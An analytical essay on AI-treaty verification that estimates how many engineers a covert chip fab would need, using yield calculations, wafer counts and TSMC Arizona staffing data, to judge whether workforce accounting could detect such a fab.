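# How Many People a Secret Chip Fab Would Need to Make AI Chips That Matter

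## What a fab's engineers do, and why their number matters

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A few very advanced fabs make nearly all the chips used to train large AI systems. Proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore tend to rely on tracking those chips. States would declare the chips they own, and inspectors would follow each new chip from the fab to the data centre. A state that wanted to evade the agreement could try to build a covert fab, one it does not declare to the other parties.

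A secret fab would need engineers as well as land, power, machines and materials. Few people can run an advanced chip process, and an inspectorate could in principle trace them through their degrees, employers and colleagues, count them, and check whether any are missing. The count would help only if the fab employed enough of them for their absence to be noticeable, so the number to estimate is the smallest staff that could run the fab.

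### From wafer to AI chip

The work has three stages: design, fabrication and packaging. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that a company such as Nvidia designs a chip for one fab's process, using a kit of rules and data that the fab supplies. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. The result is a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. A mask maker uses these files to produce photomasks, which work like stencils for light.

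Fabrication starts with a bare wafer, typically 300 mm across. Machines then build the circuit in layers. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of insulator, conductor or semiconductor. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist, and a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask onto it. Developing the resist opens gaps in the shape of the pattern. An etching machine removes the film under the gaps, and a cleaning step takes off the leftover resist. At some stages an ion implanter adds dopants, substances that change how the silicon conducts. Polishing with a chemical slurry removes excess material and flattens the surface for the next layer. Measuring machines check the wafer along the way, because a defect costs less if someone finds it early. The wafer goes through this cycle many times, first to form the transistors and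 then to form the metal layers that wire them together.

The whole sequence runs to hundreds of steps, and the losses multiply. Suppose there are 500 steps and each ruins one die in a thousand (a die is a single chip cut from the wafer). Then 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, of the dies survive. If each step ruins one die in two hundred, only about 8 percent survive. Real faults are not spread so evenly, but the calculation shows how a fab can have all the right machines and still make very few working chips.

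Finished wafers usually go to a different plant for packaging. Workers and machines there cut the wafers into dies, test them, encase the good ones and test again at extreme temperatures and voltages. AI chips need more elaborate packaging. For Nvidia's H100, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts the processor die beside six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from a different kind of factory.

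### Who does what

IAPS describes fabrication as almost fully automated, with engineers and technicians overseeing, maintaining and improving it. That is still a lot of work, and four kinds of engineer do most of it.

A process engineer sets and controls the recipe for one type of step. In etching, the recipe is the gases, pressure, power, temperature and time. The engineer tends to start the day by checking whether the night's line widths and film thicknesses stayed within limits and which batches the control system has put on hold. The engineer decides whether to release a held batch, redo the step or scrap the wafers, then spends the rest of the day on trials meant to make the recipe tolerate more variation. Skill in etching does not carry over well to lithography or implantation, so a fab needs specialists in each, however few wafers it makes.

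Integration engineers are responsible for the whole sequence of steps. A new etch recipe may give cleaner edges but leave a surface that a later film sticks to badly, and someone working only on etching wouldn't see the problem. To catch such problems, an integration engineer splits a batch of wafers, runs each half through a different version of the sequence, and compares how the finished transistors behave. An advanced wafer can spend around three months in the fab, so each full comparison can take about that long.

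Equipment engineers install, maintain and repair the machines. Chambers get dirty and parts wear out, so the engineers or technicians replace parts on a schedule. They also trace the causes of breakdowns and run test wafers to confirm that a repaired machine gives the same results as similar machines before it returns to production. The machines' manufacturers send their own service engineers to do some of this work.

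Yield engineers start by looking at where the failed dies are on a wafer. A ring of failures around the edge, a scratch, and a fault that repeats at the same spot in every exposure each suggest a different cause. The repeating fault, for example, may come from a speck on the photomask. The engineer checks which machines the bad wafers had in common, cuts a die open under an electron microscope if necessary, and takes the finding to whoever can fix the problem.

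Fabs run day and night because the machines are too expensive to leave idle and some wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Holidays, illness and training raise that to 4.9 if each person is present for 45 weeks out of 52. This is why the usual rule is four to five people per post. Twenty such posts take nearly a hundred people. A state willing to impose 60-hour weeks could get by with about three per post, though they would make more mistakes.

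The multiplier of five applies only to staff who are needed around the clock, such as maintenance technicians and the engineers who release held batches. Most integration and yield engineers work days, perhaps with a colleague on call, so multiplying the whole staff by five would greatly overstate its size. A fab half the size also needs more than half the staff. Its machines need roughly half the maintenance, but its wafers still go through the same hundreds of steps, and each type of step still needs someone who understands it.

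### Why an agreement would have to rule out covert fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the kind of treaty a covert fab would undermine. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require supervision of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored building.

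All of that works on chips the inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split enforcement into three tasks: stop monitored chips from breaking the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find the chips that are already hidden. If the second task succeeds, the third is a search for a fixed stock left over from before the agreement. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI guesses that this stock might be anywhere from 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips). MIRI expects the stock to shrink as chips burn out, but a covert fab would add to it.

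For much the same reason, the treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book arguing for such a halt, are stricter about chip-making machines than about chips. A chip lasts a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many. According to the notes, even a complete ban on new AI chips would require monitoring fabs to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chip.

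Searching for hidden data centres is a weak substitute for monitoring chip production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide clusters of a few thousand chips each, "if they have the chips to begin with". They conclude that inspectors should track chips from the point of manufacture, and acknowledge that many verification methods therefore fail unless secret chip production is infeasible.

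Workforce accounting is one possible check on that. Analysts would estimate how many chip engineers a country ought to have, based on graduates, past employment and migration, and compare the total with the number they can find in declared jobs. A gap larger than the likely counting error would need explaining. The idea resembles nuclear safeguards, in which states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts, but engineers are harder to account for than uranium because they retire, emigrate and change careers. For AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) already estimates that the number of people relevant to frontier development is in the thousands or tens of thousands. Interest in the method is still narrow. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include monitoring where researchers work, and Scher is an author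 of both.

### What the verification literature says about covert fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten make the firmest claim, that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because a fab able to do so is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for some years. They offer no source or calculation for it, though they work out the power and cooling of hidden data centres in some detail. Scher and Thiergart are more tentative. They write that a covert supply chain "appears very difficult" to build, and that tracking critical machines would probably prevent secret production for years. They add that very capable AI might one day find new ways to make chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, discusses a manufacturing method that would need no massive fab and describes it as unlikely in the near term.

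These judgements rely on the same fact, that the supply chain is narrow. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processor dies. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. This is good evidence that a country with no chip industry could not copy the chain in secret, but weaker evidence about a country that already has fabs, machines and thousands of trained engineers, and could move some of them out of sight. MIRI concedes in its post that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips.

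Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the situation to get worse, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous system. A violation will then take fewer chips, which will make a covert fab feasible. Needing fewer chips would surely make the fab smaller, since it would process fewer wafers on fewer machines, but it would not necessarily make the work simpler. A fab that makes a tenth as many chips by the same process needs the same specialists to master the same sequence of steps. The work gets simpler only if the lower requirement lets the state settle for older, less efficient chips. The number of engineers could therefore fall much more slowly than the number of wafers, which would help anyone trying to count the engineers.

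They think a fab would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the search for data centres would fail before the search for fabs. They find this somewhat reassuring, but if the search for data centres fails, the agreement has little left except control over new chips.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists three ways to look for an undeclared fab. States can search for secret construction with satellites and other national technical means, monitor fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of machines or materials, and demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Baker adds human sources, through tips and a broad right to interview people. Later lists are similar. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes surveillance for new fabs and controls on equipment, and *Toward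 a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a register of critical components so that regulators can trace them.

The nuclear record that Baker reviews is a reason not to rely on declared sites alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although all the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. Nuclear inspectors can also look for the distinctive particles that uranium enrichment scatters, which instruments can detect at some distance. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

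That makes evidence from people more important, which is a second reason the size of the staff matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies whistleblower programmes as a check on large-scale AI computing. It rates their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. The same would apply to a fab, where a staff of thousands would include many more potential whistleblowers than a staff of two hundred.

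Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for the size of that staff, and neither do Baker's list of detection methods or Scher and Thiergart's entries on secret chip production. The closest is Scher and Thiergart's remark that "hundreds to thousands of experts" could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. That range covers three professions, and it describes a pool of leading experts rather than the payroll of a plant. MIRI's post, counting far more loosely, puts the employees of relevant hardware companies at around a million. The two figures are at least a hundredfold apart, and neither is an estimate of the staff a small fab needs.

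*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a hidden network of about 130 small data centres, enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would need at least one or two full-time people for maintenance. A fab would need 4.9 people to staff just one post round the clock.

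## How much output would matter, in chips and wafers

A hidden fab is worth building only if its chips give a state a capability its rivals lack, so the output it needs depends on how much computing power everyone else can use. Ten thousand H100s would be a very small share of a large American AI company's computing power today. But if a treaty stopped everyone else from training large models, a state with that many hidden H100s might be the only one still doing so.

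### Today's clusters and the world's stock

Such comparisons usually use H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit from the research group Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* database calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy because chips in use can fall short of their specifications. Common reasons are slow memory, weak links between chips and immature software, and a new chip from a hidden fab could suffer from all three.

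Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold 20.2 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if, as Epoch AI assumes, a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI.

Colossus 1, now owned by SpaceXAI, set the record for the largest single site in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e. Meta's Prometheus took the record in February 2026 with 490,000, and held it again in May with 760,000. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million from July, and expected no site to be much larger before the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by electricity instead, and in November it ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which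 Anthropic uses, slightly ahead of Colossus 2. The order depends on how efficient each site's chips are, but a million H100e is a reasonable round figure for the largest site at the end of 2026. The largest training run may use fewer chips, because one site can run many jobs at once.

In a world without limits, a fab making 100,000 H100e a year would add half a percent to the 2025 stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some 480,000 of those arrived in 2025 alone, far more than the fab would make in a year. A state that can buy chips illegally at that rate has little reason to build a secret fab. The fab becomes attractive once an agreement tracks every chip made in known factories, leaving smugglers nothing to divert.

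### What an agreement leaves to everyone else

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would limit a training run to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

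We can calculate how long a hidden cluster would need to pass that limit. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume half the peak speed when they estimate training costs, or about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per chip.

| H100e in one cluster | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
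|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days | 3 weeks |

The treaty would let anyone run at most 16 H100s in an undeclared building, and these would take two years to reach the compute limit. Ten thousand would take little more than a day. A chip with poor software might run at a quarter of its peak speed instead of half, which would double all the times in the table but not change the conclusion that 10,000 H100e are plainly enough to matter under this treaty. The number of chips needed to matter would also fall over the years as algorithms improved, though the treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow that.

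The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, recommends a much more permissive agreement in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Under this agreement, called Plan A, the US and China would let AI progress continue at a controlled pace and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that each country would move its chips into data centres that the other can audit. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure that new chips went there too.

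The legal stock in this scenario is about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of it goes to AI research and development. In one branch, China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100e, equal to about 0.25% of the legal stock.

That branch is on the low side of what the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide. *Plan A* estimates that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, not accounting for the chance that someone finds the chips later. These estimates assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China and the US act competently, with the US carrying out its part of the plan.

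These chips would all exist when the deal began, and a covert fab's output would add to them. Astral Codex Ten says new chips would be easy to control because only a few factories can make them, all in the US, China, or countries that depend on one of the two. That is a good argument about known factories, but it depends on there being no secret ones.

Even the diverted chips would not bring a decisive advantage quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports AI Futures Project's calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach one. The calculation relies on a guess about how much progress depends on computing power. AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) to go six times more slowly with a tenth of the chips for research, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same rule held at smaller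 scales, a project with 100,000 H100e would move about eight times more slowly than one with 1.5 million.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has said much the same of a secret project with 100,000 GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip). He doesn't think it would give a state much strategic advantage under Plan A, but he thinks it might if states had halted AI and dismantled the chip supply chain. He imagines such a world in 2040, when people are used to living without the lost computers and talks on restarting AI have made no progress. The secret project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research, and its rivals would have few chips with which to catch up. Kokotajlo doesn't find it obvious how this would turn out. Neither the sixfold rule nor the scenario resolves the question, because even a slow project would have time to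 advance during a long halt.

Plan A protects against small secret projects by letting the legal stock of chips grow. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra chips are "dry tinder," because their owners could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the deal broke down. AI Futures Project would like someone to work out a version that restrains AI mainly by limiting chips. That version would leave fewer chips available for dangerous research after a breakdown, but each hidden chip would be a larger share of the total, so a covert fab would matter more.

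### Three yearly outputs

Three round figures cover the ground between these cases: 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 H100e a year.

Ten thousand chips a year would matter under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, but would hardly matter without one. Ten thousand is also the low end of MIRI's guess at how many untracked chips would be left over from before a halt, so one year's production could double the hidden stock.

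A state making 100,000 chips a year could fill a data center as large as the world's biggest in September 2024. That would be a serious breach of any strict halt, but under Plan A those chips would be 0.05 percent of the legal stock, and the state would need many years of production before anyone had reason to worry.

A fab making 500,000 H100e a year would, in its first full year, match the whole secret project in Plan A's Chinese branch. The largest site in the world had about 500,000 H100e in February 2026. Of the three outputs, only this one might soon matter under a permissive agreement. It is of the same order of magnitude as the amount smuggled into China in 2025.

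### From chips to wafers

The fab size needed for these outputs depends on how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of them work, and how much each contributes to the output. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor of the 7 nm class (the name of a generation of manufacturing processes a few years behind the best), is a suitable example. Its area is about 665 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

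A value of 0.32 H100e for this die corresponds to about 630 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Huawei's later Ascend 910C, which joins two such dies, provides a rough check. The Council on Foreign Relations cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, or 0.30 H100e per die. The close match is partly luck, because the first figure is based on peak speed and the second on observed performance, but using 0.30 would raise the wafer counts by only 7 percent.

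A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer of diameter d, when each die has area A, is

dies per wafer = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. For a 300 mm wafer, that is 70,686 ÷ 665, or 106. The second term subtracts the dies that would hang over the wafer's round edge. It divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square 665 mm² die, 942 ÷ 36.5, which gives 26. That leaves about 80 whole dies.

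Some of the 80 will have defects. The simplest yield formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones, and that a single one kills a die:

yield = exp(−A × D0)

Here D0 is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and A × D0 is the average number of fatal defects per die. With D0 = 0.2, a die of 6.65 cm² has 1.33 on average. The chance that it has none is exp(−1.33), or 26 percent. So 21 of the 80 dies work, and at 0.32 H100e each, together they provide 6.8 H100e.

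At 6.8 H100e per wafer, making 100,000 H100e a year takes about 14,700 wafers, or about 1,200 a month. The other two outputs need proportionally more or fewer wafers.

| Yearly output | Wafers per month at D0 = 0.1 | At D0 = 0.2 | At D0 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 60 | 120 | 900 |
| 100,000 H100e | 630 | 1,200 | 9,000 |
| 500,000 H100e | 3,100 | 6,100 | 45,000 |

A full-size advanced fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month, so with good yields a small fab would be enough for any of the three outputs. The lowest would take four wafers a day.

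Defect density (D0) matters about as much as the choice of target. A fab that starts 1,200 wafers a month makes 100,000 H100e a year at a D0 of 0.2 but fewer than 14,000 at 0.5, with the same building and machines. The difference comes from the work of yield engineers and the process engineers who act on their findings. A mature line at a leading manufacturer can get below 0.2, while a new line usually starts much higher. Estimates for Chinese fabs vary widely. A state that had too few of these engineers would need several times as many wafers for the same output, and therefore more machines and more people to maintain them.

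The figures for D0 = 0.5 are probably too pessimistic, though, because real defects tend to cluster, and several defects on one die ruin only that die. Engineers often allow for this with the formula yield = (1 + A × D0/α)<sup>−α</sup>, in which a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 3, a fairly typical value, the yield at D0 = 0.5 is 11 percent instead of 4 percent, and the middle output needs about 3,000 wafers a month instead of 9,000. At D0 = 0.2 the correction is much smaller, from 1,200 wafers a month to about 970.

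But losses elsewhere would raise the number of wafers needed. If the fab scrapped a tenth of its wafers before they were finished, and packaging ruined a tenth of the good dies, 1,200 wafers a month would become 1,500. Experiments by the integration engineers would also use wafers. Fabs usually move wafers in batches of 25, so the lowest output, 120 wafers a month, is about five batches. Two more batches for experiments would raise it to 170 wafers, but would add less than 1% to an output of 6,100. None of these counts includes the wafers for high-bandwidth memory.

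### Smaller dies, salvaged dies and patience

The designers of a covert chip could make the die smaller. If a die had half the area and did half the work (0.16 H100e), about 176 would fit on a wafer, slightly more than twice as many, because smaller dies waste less of the wafer's edge. The larger gain is in yield, which would rise from 26 to 51 percent at D0 = 0.2 because each defect would destroy half as much silicon. A wafer would then give 14.5 H100e, and the middle output would take about 575 wafers a month instead of 1,200.

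Smaller dies help more when the fab is worse. At D0 = 0.5, halving the die cuts the middle output from 9,000 wafers a month to 1,560. Quartering it cuts the output to 640, against 390 at D0 = 0.2, so a poor process adds far fewer wafers than it did with the large die. But the state then has to package and connect four times as many dies for the same computing power, and data moves more slowly between dies than within one. These figures also leave out the area on each small die taken up by the circuits that link it to the others.

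Another remedy is to sell dies that partly work. An AI processor consists largely of identical cores, and the maker can switch off a faulty one. Nvidia does this with the H100, which has 144 processing units on the die and 132 in use. Suppose that 25 cores take up 70 percent of the 665 mm² die, and that the fab accepts dies with one defect if it is in a core. At D0 = 0.2, the share of usable dies rises from 26 to 51 percent. The salvaged dies lose a twenty-fifth of their speed, and the number of wafers needed for the middle output drops to about 650 a month. At D0 = 0.5, it drops from 9,000 to 2,800. A yield that a company or an analyst reports may already include salvaged dies, in which case applying this correction would count the benefit twice.

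A more advanced process would also save wafers. The H100, which the Institute for Progress notes is made on TSMC's 4 nm process, has an 814 mm² die and is worth one H100e by definition. With D0 = 0.2 and no salvage, a wafer of H100s would yield about 12.5 H100e, nearly twice as much as a wafer of the 7 nm-class dies. The middle output would then need about 670 wafers a month. Halving the 7 nm-class die or salvaging faulty ones would save about as many wafers, and a covert fab could avoid a process that is harder to run and harder to find machines for.

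The state could also build up its stock of chips over several years. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, and the Institute for Progress finds that companies have kept using older generations for frontier training for roughly four. Four years of production at the three outputs would give the state 40,000, 400,000 or 2 million H100e. Two million is more than Plan A's median for diverted chips and about twice the size of today's largest site. A state that wanted 100,000 H100e in total could make 25,000 a year for four years, which takes about 300 wafers a month instead of the 1,200 needed to make them all in one year. It would first have to spend years building the fab and raising its yields.

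The value of stockpiling chips slowly again depends on what everyone else does. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2024. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by more than a hundred, and a stock that seemed large at the start would look trivial. Under a halt, the limits stay fixed, so a chip made in the first year is just as useful in the fourth if it still runs. A strict agreement therefore makes a small, slow fab more worthwhile. But running slowly also means the fab's engineers must be missing from declared jobs for years, which gives anyone counting them several chances to notice.

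## TSMC in Arizona: the staff of a full-size fab

Anyone looking for missing engineers needs to know roughly how many a fab employs, and staffing figures are easiest to find for large commercial fabs. TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is a useful case because it is far from the company's home in Taiwan, so TSMC had to hire or send nearly everyone who works there. The site is much larger than a covert fab would need to be, so its headcount is only a starting point.

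### Staff, wafers and yield

TSMC plans ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Only one fab makes chips so far. It has run N4, a 4 nm-class process, in volume since late 2024. TSMC had more than 3,500 employees in the state in July 2026, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) still gave the number as 3,500 in December.

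Some of those people probably work on the second fab, which isn't making chips yet. TSMC finished the building in 2025 and aims to start volume production of 3 nm chips there in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Before then, it has to install the machines and get the line to produce usable chips consistently. Not all of the 3,500 are technical staff, since TSMC also recruits for human resources, finance and supply chain at the site.

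The number of engineers is less clear. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) says only that most of the workers are engineers, who need a degree, or technicians, who don't. Two briefs from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, allow a rough estimate. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) puts scientists and engineers at 39 percent of the American fabrication workforce. *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* (Hunt, 2022) suggests that the share may be half in the most advanced fabs, because almost half of TSMC's employees had at least a master's degree in 2018. These shares would mean 1,400 to 1,750 engineers in Arizona.

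The fab's output is harder to pin down. TSMC says only that the campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers per month.

Apple's orders allow a rough estimate of the fab's output. Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the phone processors and AMD dies that dominated early production at around 100 mm² each. About 640 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and about 580 of them work if there are 0.1 defects per cm². Apple's chips would then take about 14,000 wafers a month. If they averaged only 50 mm², which is possible because some go into watches, they would take fewer than 7,000. The fab also makes chips for other customers, so it probably produces between 10,000 and 30,000 wafers a month. What follows uses the midpoint, 20,000, though it could be off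 by 50% in either direction.

The yield was good from the start. Rick Cassidy, the chief executive of TSMC Arizona, said in October 2024 that it was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. In a July 2026 announcement, the Arizona Commerce Authority described yields in Arizona and Taiwan as comparable.

Patel and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about Arizona's results. TSMC had already made 4 nm chips in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so it had worked out the settings before moving the process to Arizona. The early Arizona dies were also small, while TSMC was making Nvidia's GPUs, which are close to 800 mm², in Tainan, Taiwan. With a defect density of 0.1 per cm², the simple yield formula gives 90 percent for a 100 mm² die and 45 percent for an 800 mm² one. The results are therefore weak evidence that a new team could make large AI dies,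 especially with a process it had to develop itself.

### Where the engineers came from

TSMC's first class of American recruits had just over 250 people, according to the Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*. They included engineers, technical specialists, and staff for fab operations and human resources. TSMC now hires most of its American engineers from Arizona State University, Axios reports.

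New graduates can't run a fab by themselves. Karsten and Koslosky cite a 2023 government survey in which chip companies said that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of extra training. Hunt explains that much of the skill is unwritten and that newcomers learn it by working beside experienced engineers, so he expected TSMC to move many of its own people to any fab it built in the United States.

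TSMC sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments. By May 2026 these were coming to an end, and TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that the company might try to extend some because local talent was still short. *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable*, an article from the little-known outlet Silicon Wire, reports that when TSMC had just over 3,000 workers in Arizona, more than half were American hires. The rest were Taiwanese, mostly there temporarily to train others. If both accounts are right, between a third and a half of the staff came from Taiwan.

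Patel and colleagues put TSMC's workforce at more than 83,000, so it could spare a thousand engineers, little more than one percent of the total. A country with a smaller chip industry would have to take a much larger share of its experienced engineers to start a fab this way, and its declared fabs would be more likely to suffer.

In other ways Arizona was harder to staff than a covert fab would be. TSMC had trouble with visas, which a government moving its own citizens within the country would not need. Culture was also a problem, at least in TSMC's first American project, WaferTech, a joint venture it set up in Washington state in 1996. WaferTech took four years to get running normally, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later recalled problems with cost, people and culture there.

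The Arizona headcount also leaves out many people whose work the fab depends on. Engineers in Taiwan developed N4, and Patel and colleagues write that the fab still relies largely on TSMC's suppliers and engineering in Asia. An outside company, Linde, supplies the fab's gases, whereas TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan. An outage at Linde's plant in 2025 sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. A covert fab could do without some of these people if it copied a process that already worked at a declared fab, but it would still need someone to supply clean gas.

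### Installers and builders

TSMC planned to reach full production at the first fab in 2024. It moved the target to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled people to install the machines (Fortune, 2024). There were also disputes over safety and management. TSMC now dates volume production from late 2024, so the delay was short. It also delayed the second fab, from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

Karsten and Koslosky trace delays at large projects in Arizona and Ohio to a shortage of skilled tradespeople, particularly electricians and pipefitters who have worked in cleanrooms. Most of a fab's construction requires such workers. Patel and colleagues divide construction into three phases. Builders put up the foundations, frame and walls, then other crews install the cleanroom with its power, air and piping, and finally specialists connect each machine to the pipes and cables it needs. TSMC brought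 in contractors from Taiwan that had built its fabs there.

Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026) reports that roughly 30,000 construction workers have contributed to the site so far, and that 4,000 union tradespeople were working there in December 2026. TSMC projects more than 40,000 construction jobs for the complete site, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). The 30,000 and 40,000 figures count everyone who works there over many years. The 4,000 figure is a better guide to how many people work on construction at once, and it is already more than TSMC's entire Arizona payroll.

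A small fab would need far fewer builders, and they would leave once it was running. A count of chip engineers would also miss builders such as electricians. But if cleanroom electricians are scarce enough to delay TSMC, there are few enough of them for an inspectorate to monitor.

### The rule of 3,000

CSET's rule of thumb is that a logic fab, which makes processors rather than memory, needs about 3,000 workers. Hunt used it in 2022 to forecast how many jobs American chip subsidies would create. He expected the subsidies to produce four advanced logic fabs, up to five older-generation ones and one memory fab. For the calculation he assumed three older-generation fabs, which made seven logic fabs with 3,000 workers each. Adding 6,000 workers for the memory fab gave a total of 27,000, excluding construction workers.

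Hunt took the 3,000 figure from a 2020 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body, rather than deriving it from a list of machines or jobs. He also cites GlobalFoundries, which created 3,500 jobs at its fab in Malta, New York. The Malta fab does not make the most advanced chips, and Hunt uses 3,000 for both old and new processes. He doesn't say how many wafers such a fab would make. His figure is therefore a reasonable average for a large commercial fab, but it can't be used to estimate how many staff a fab a tenth or a hundredth of the size would need.

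TSMC's own projections are lower than Hunt's 3,000 per fab. It expects 6,000 employees at its first three Arizona fabs, and Taiwan News reports a plan for 12,000 at six. Both figures work out to 2,000 per fab. Fabs on one site can share laboratories, utilities and offices, which may explain some of the difference.

These numbers don't reliably show how much of the staff is fixed, meaning needed regardless of output. Going from 3,500 people at one working fab to 6,000 at three adds 1,250 per fab, which implies a fixed staff of 2,250. That estimate is too high, because the 3,500 include Taiwanese trainers who will go home and probably people hired early for the second fab. TSMC also expects the staff to double exactly when the site grows from three fabs to six, which implies no fixed staff at all. The figures for three and six fabs are round numbers from the company's plans, and they describe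 adding full-size fabs to a site rather than shrinking one.

### Why dividing by output misleads

With 3,500 staff and an estimated 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC Arizona has 175 workers per 1,000 monthly wafers. At 10,000 wafers the ratio would be 350, and at 30,000 it would be 117. If only 2,000 of the staff belong to the first fab, the ratio at 20,000 wafers falls to 100. Hunt's figure of 3,000 workers would also give a ratio of 100 in a fab that made 30,000 wafers a month.

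A covert fab making 100,000 H100e a year would process about 1,200 wafers a month at a defect density of 0.2. At 175 people per 1,000 wafers a month, it would need 210 people. A fab making 10,000 H100e a year would process 120 wafers a month and need 21 people. The second figure can't be right, because 21 people could keep only four posts staffed around the clock, and the fab has to carry out hundreds of steps on a dozen or so very different kinds of machine.

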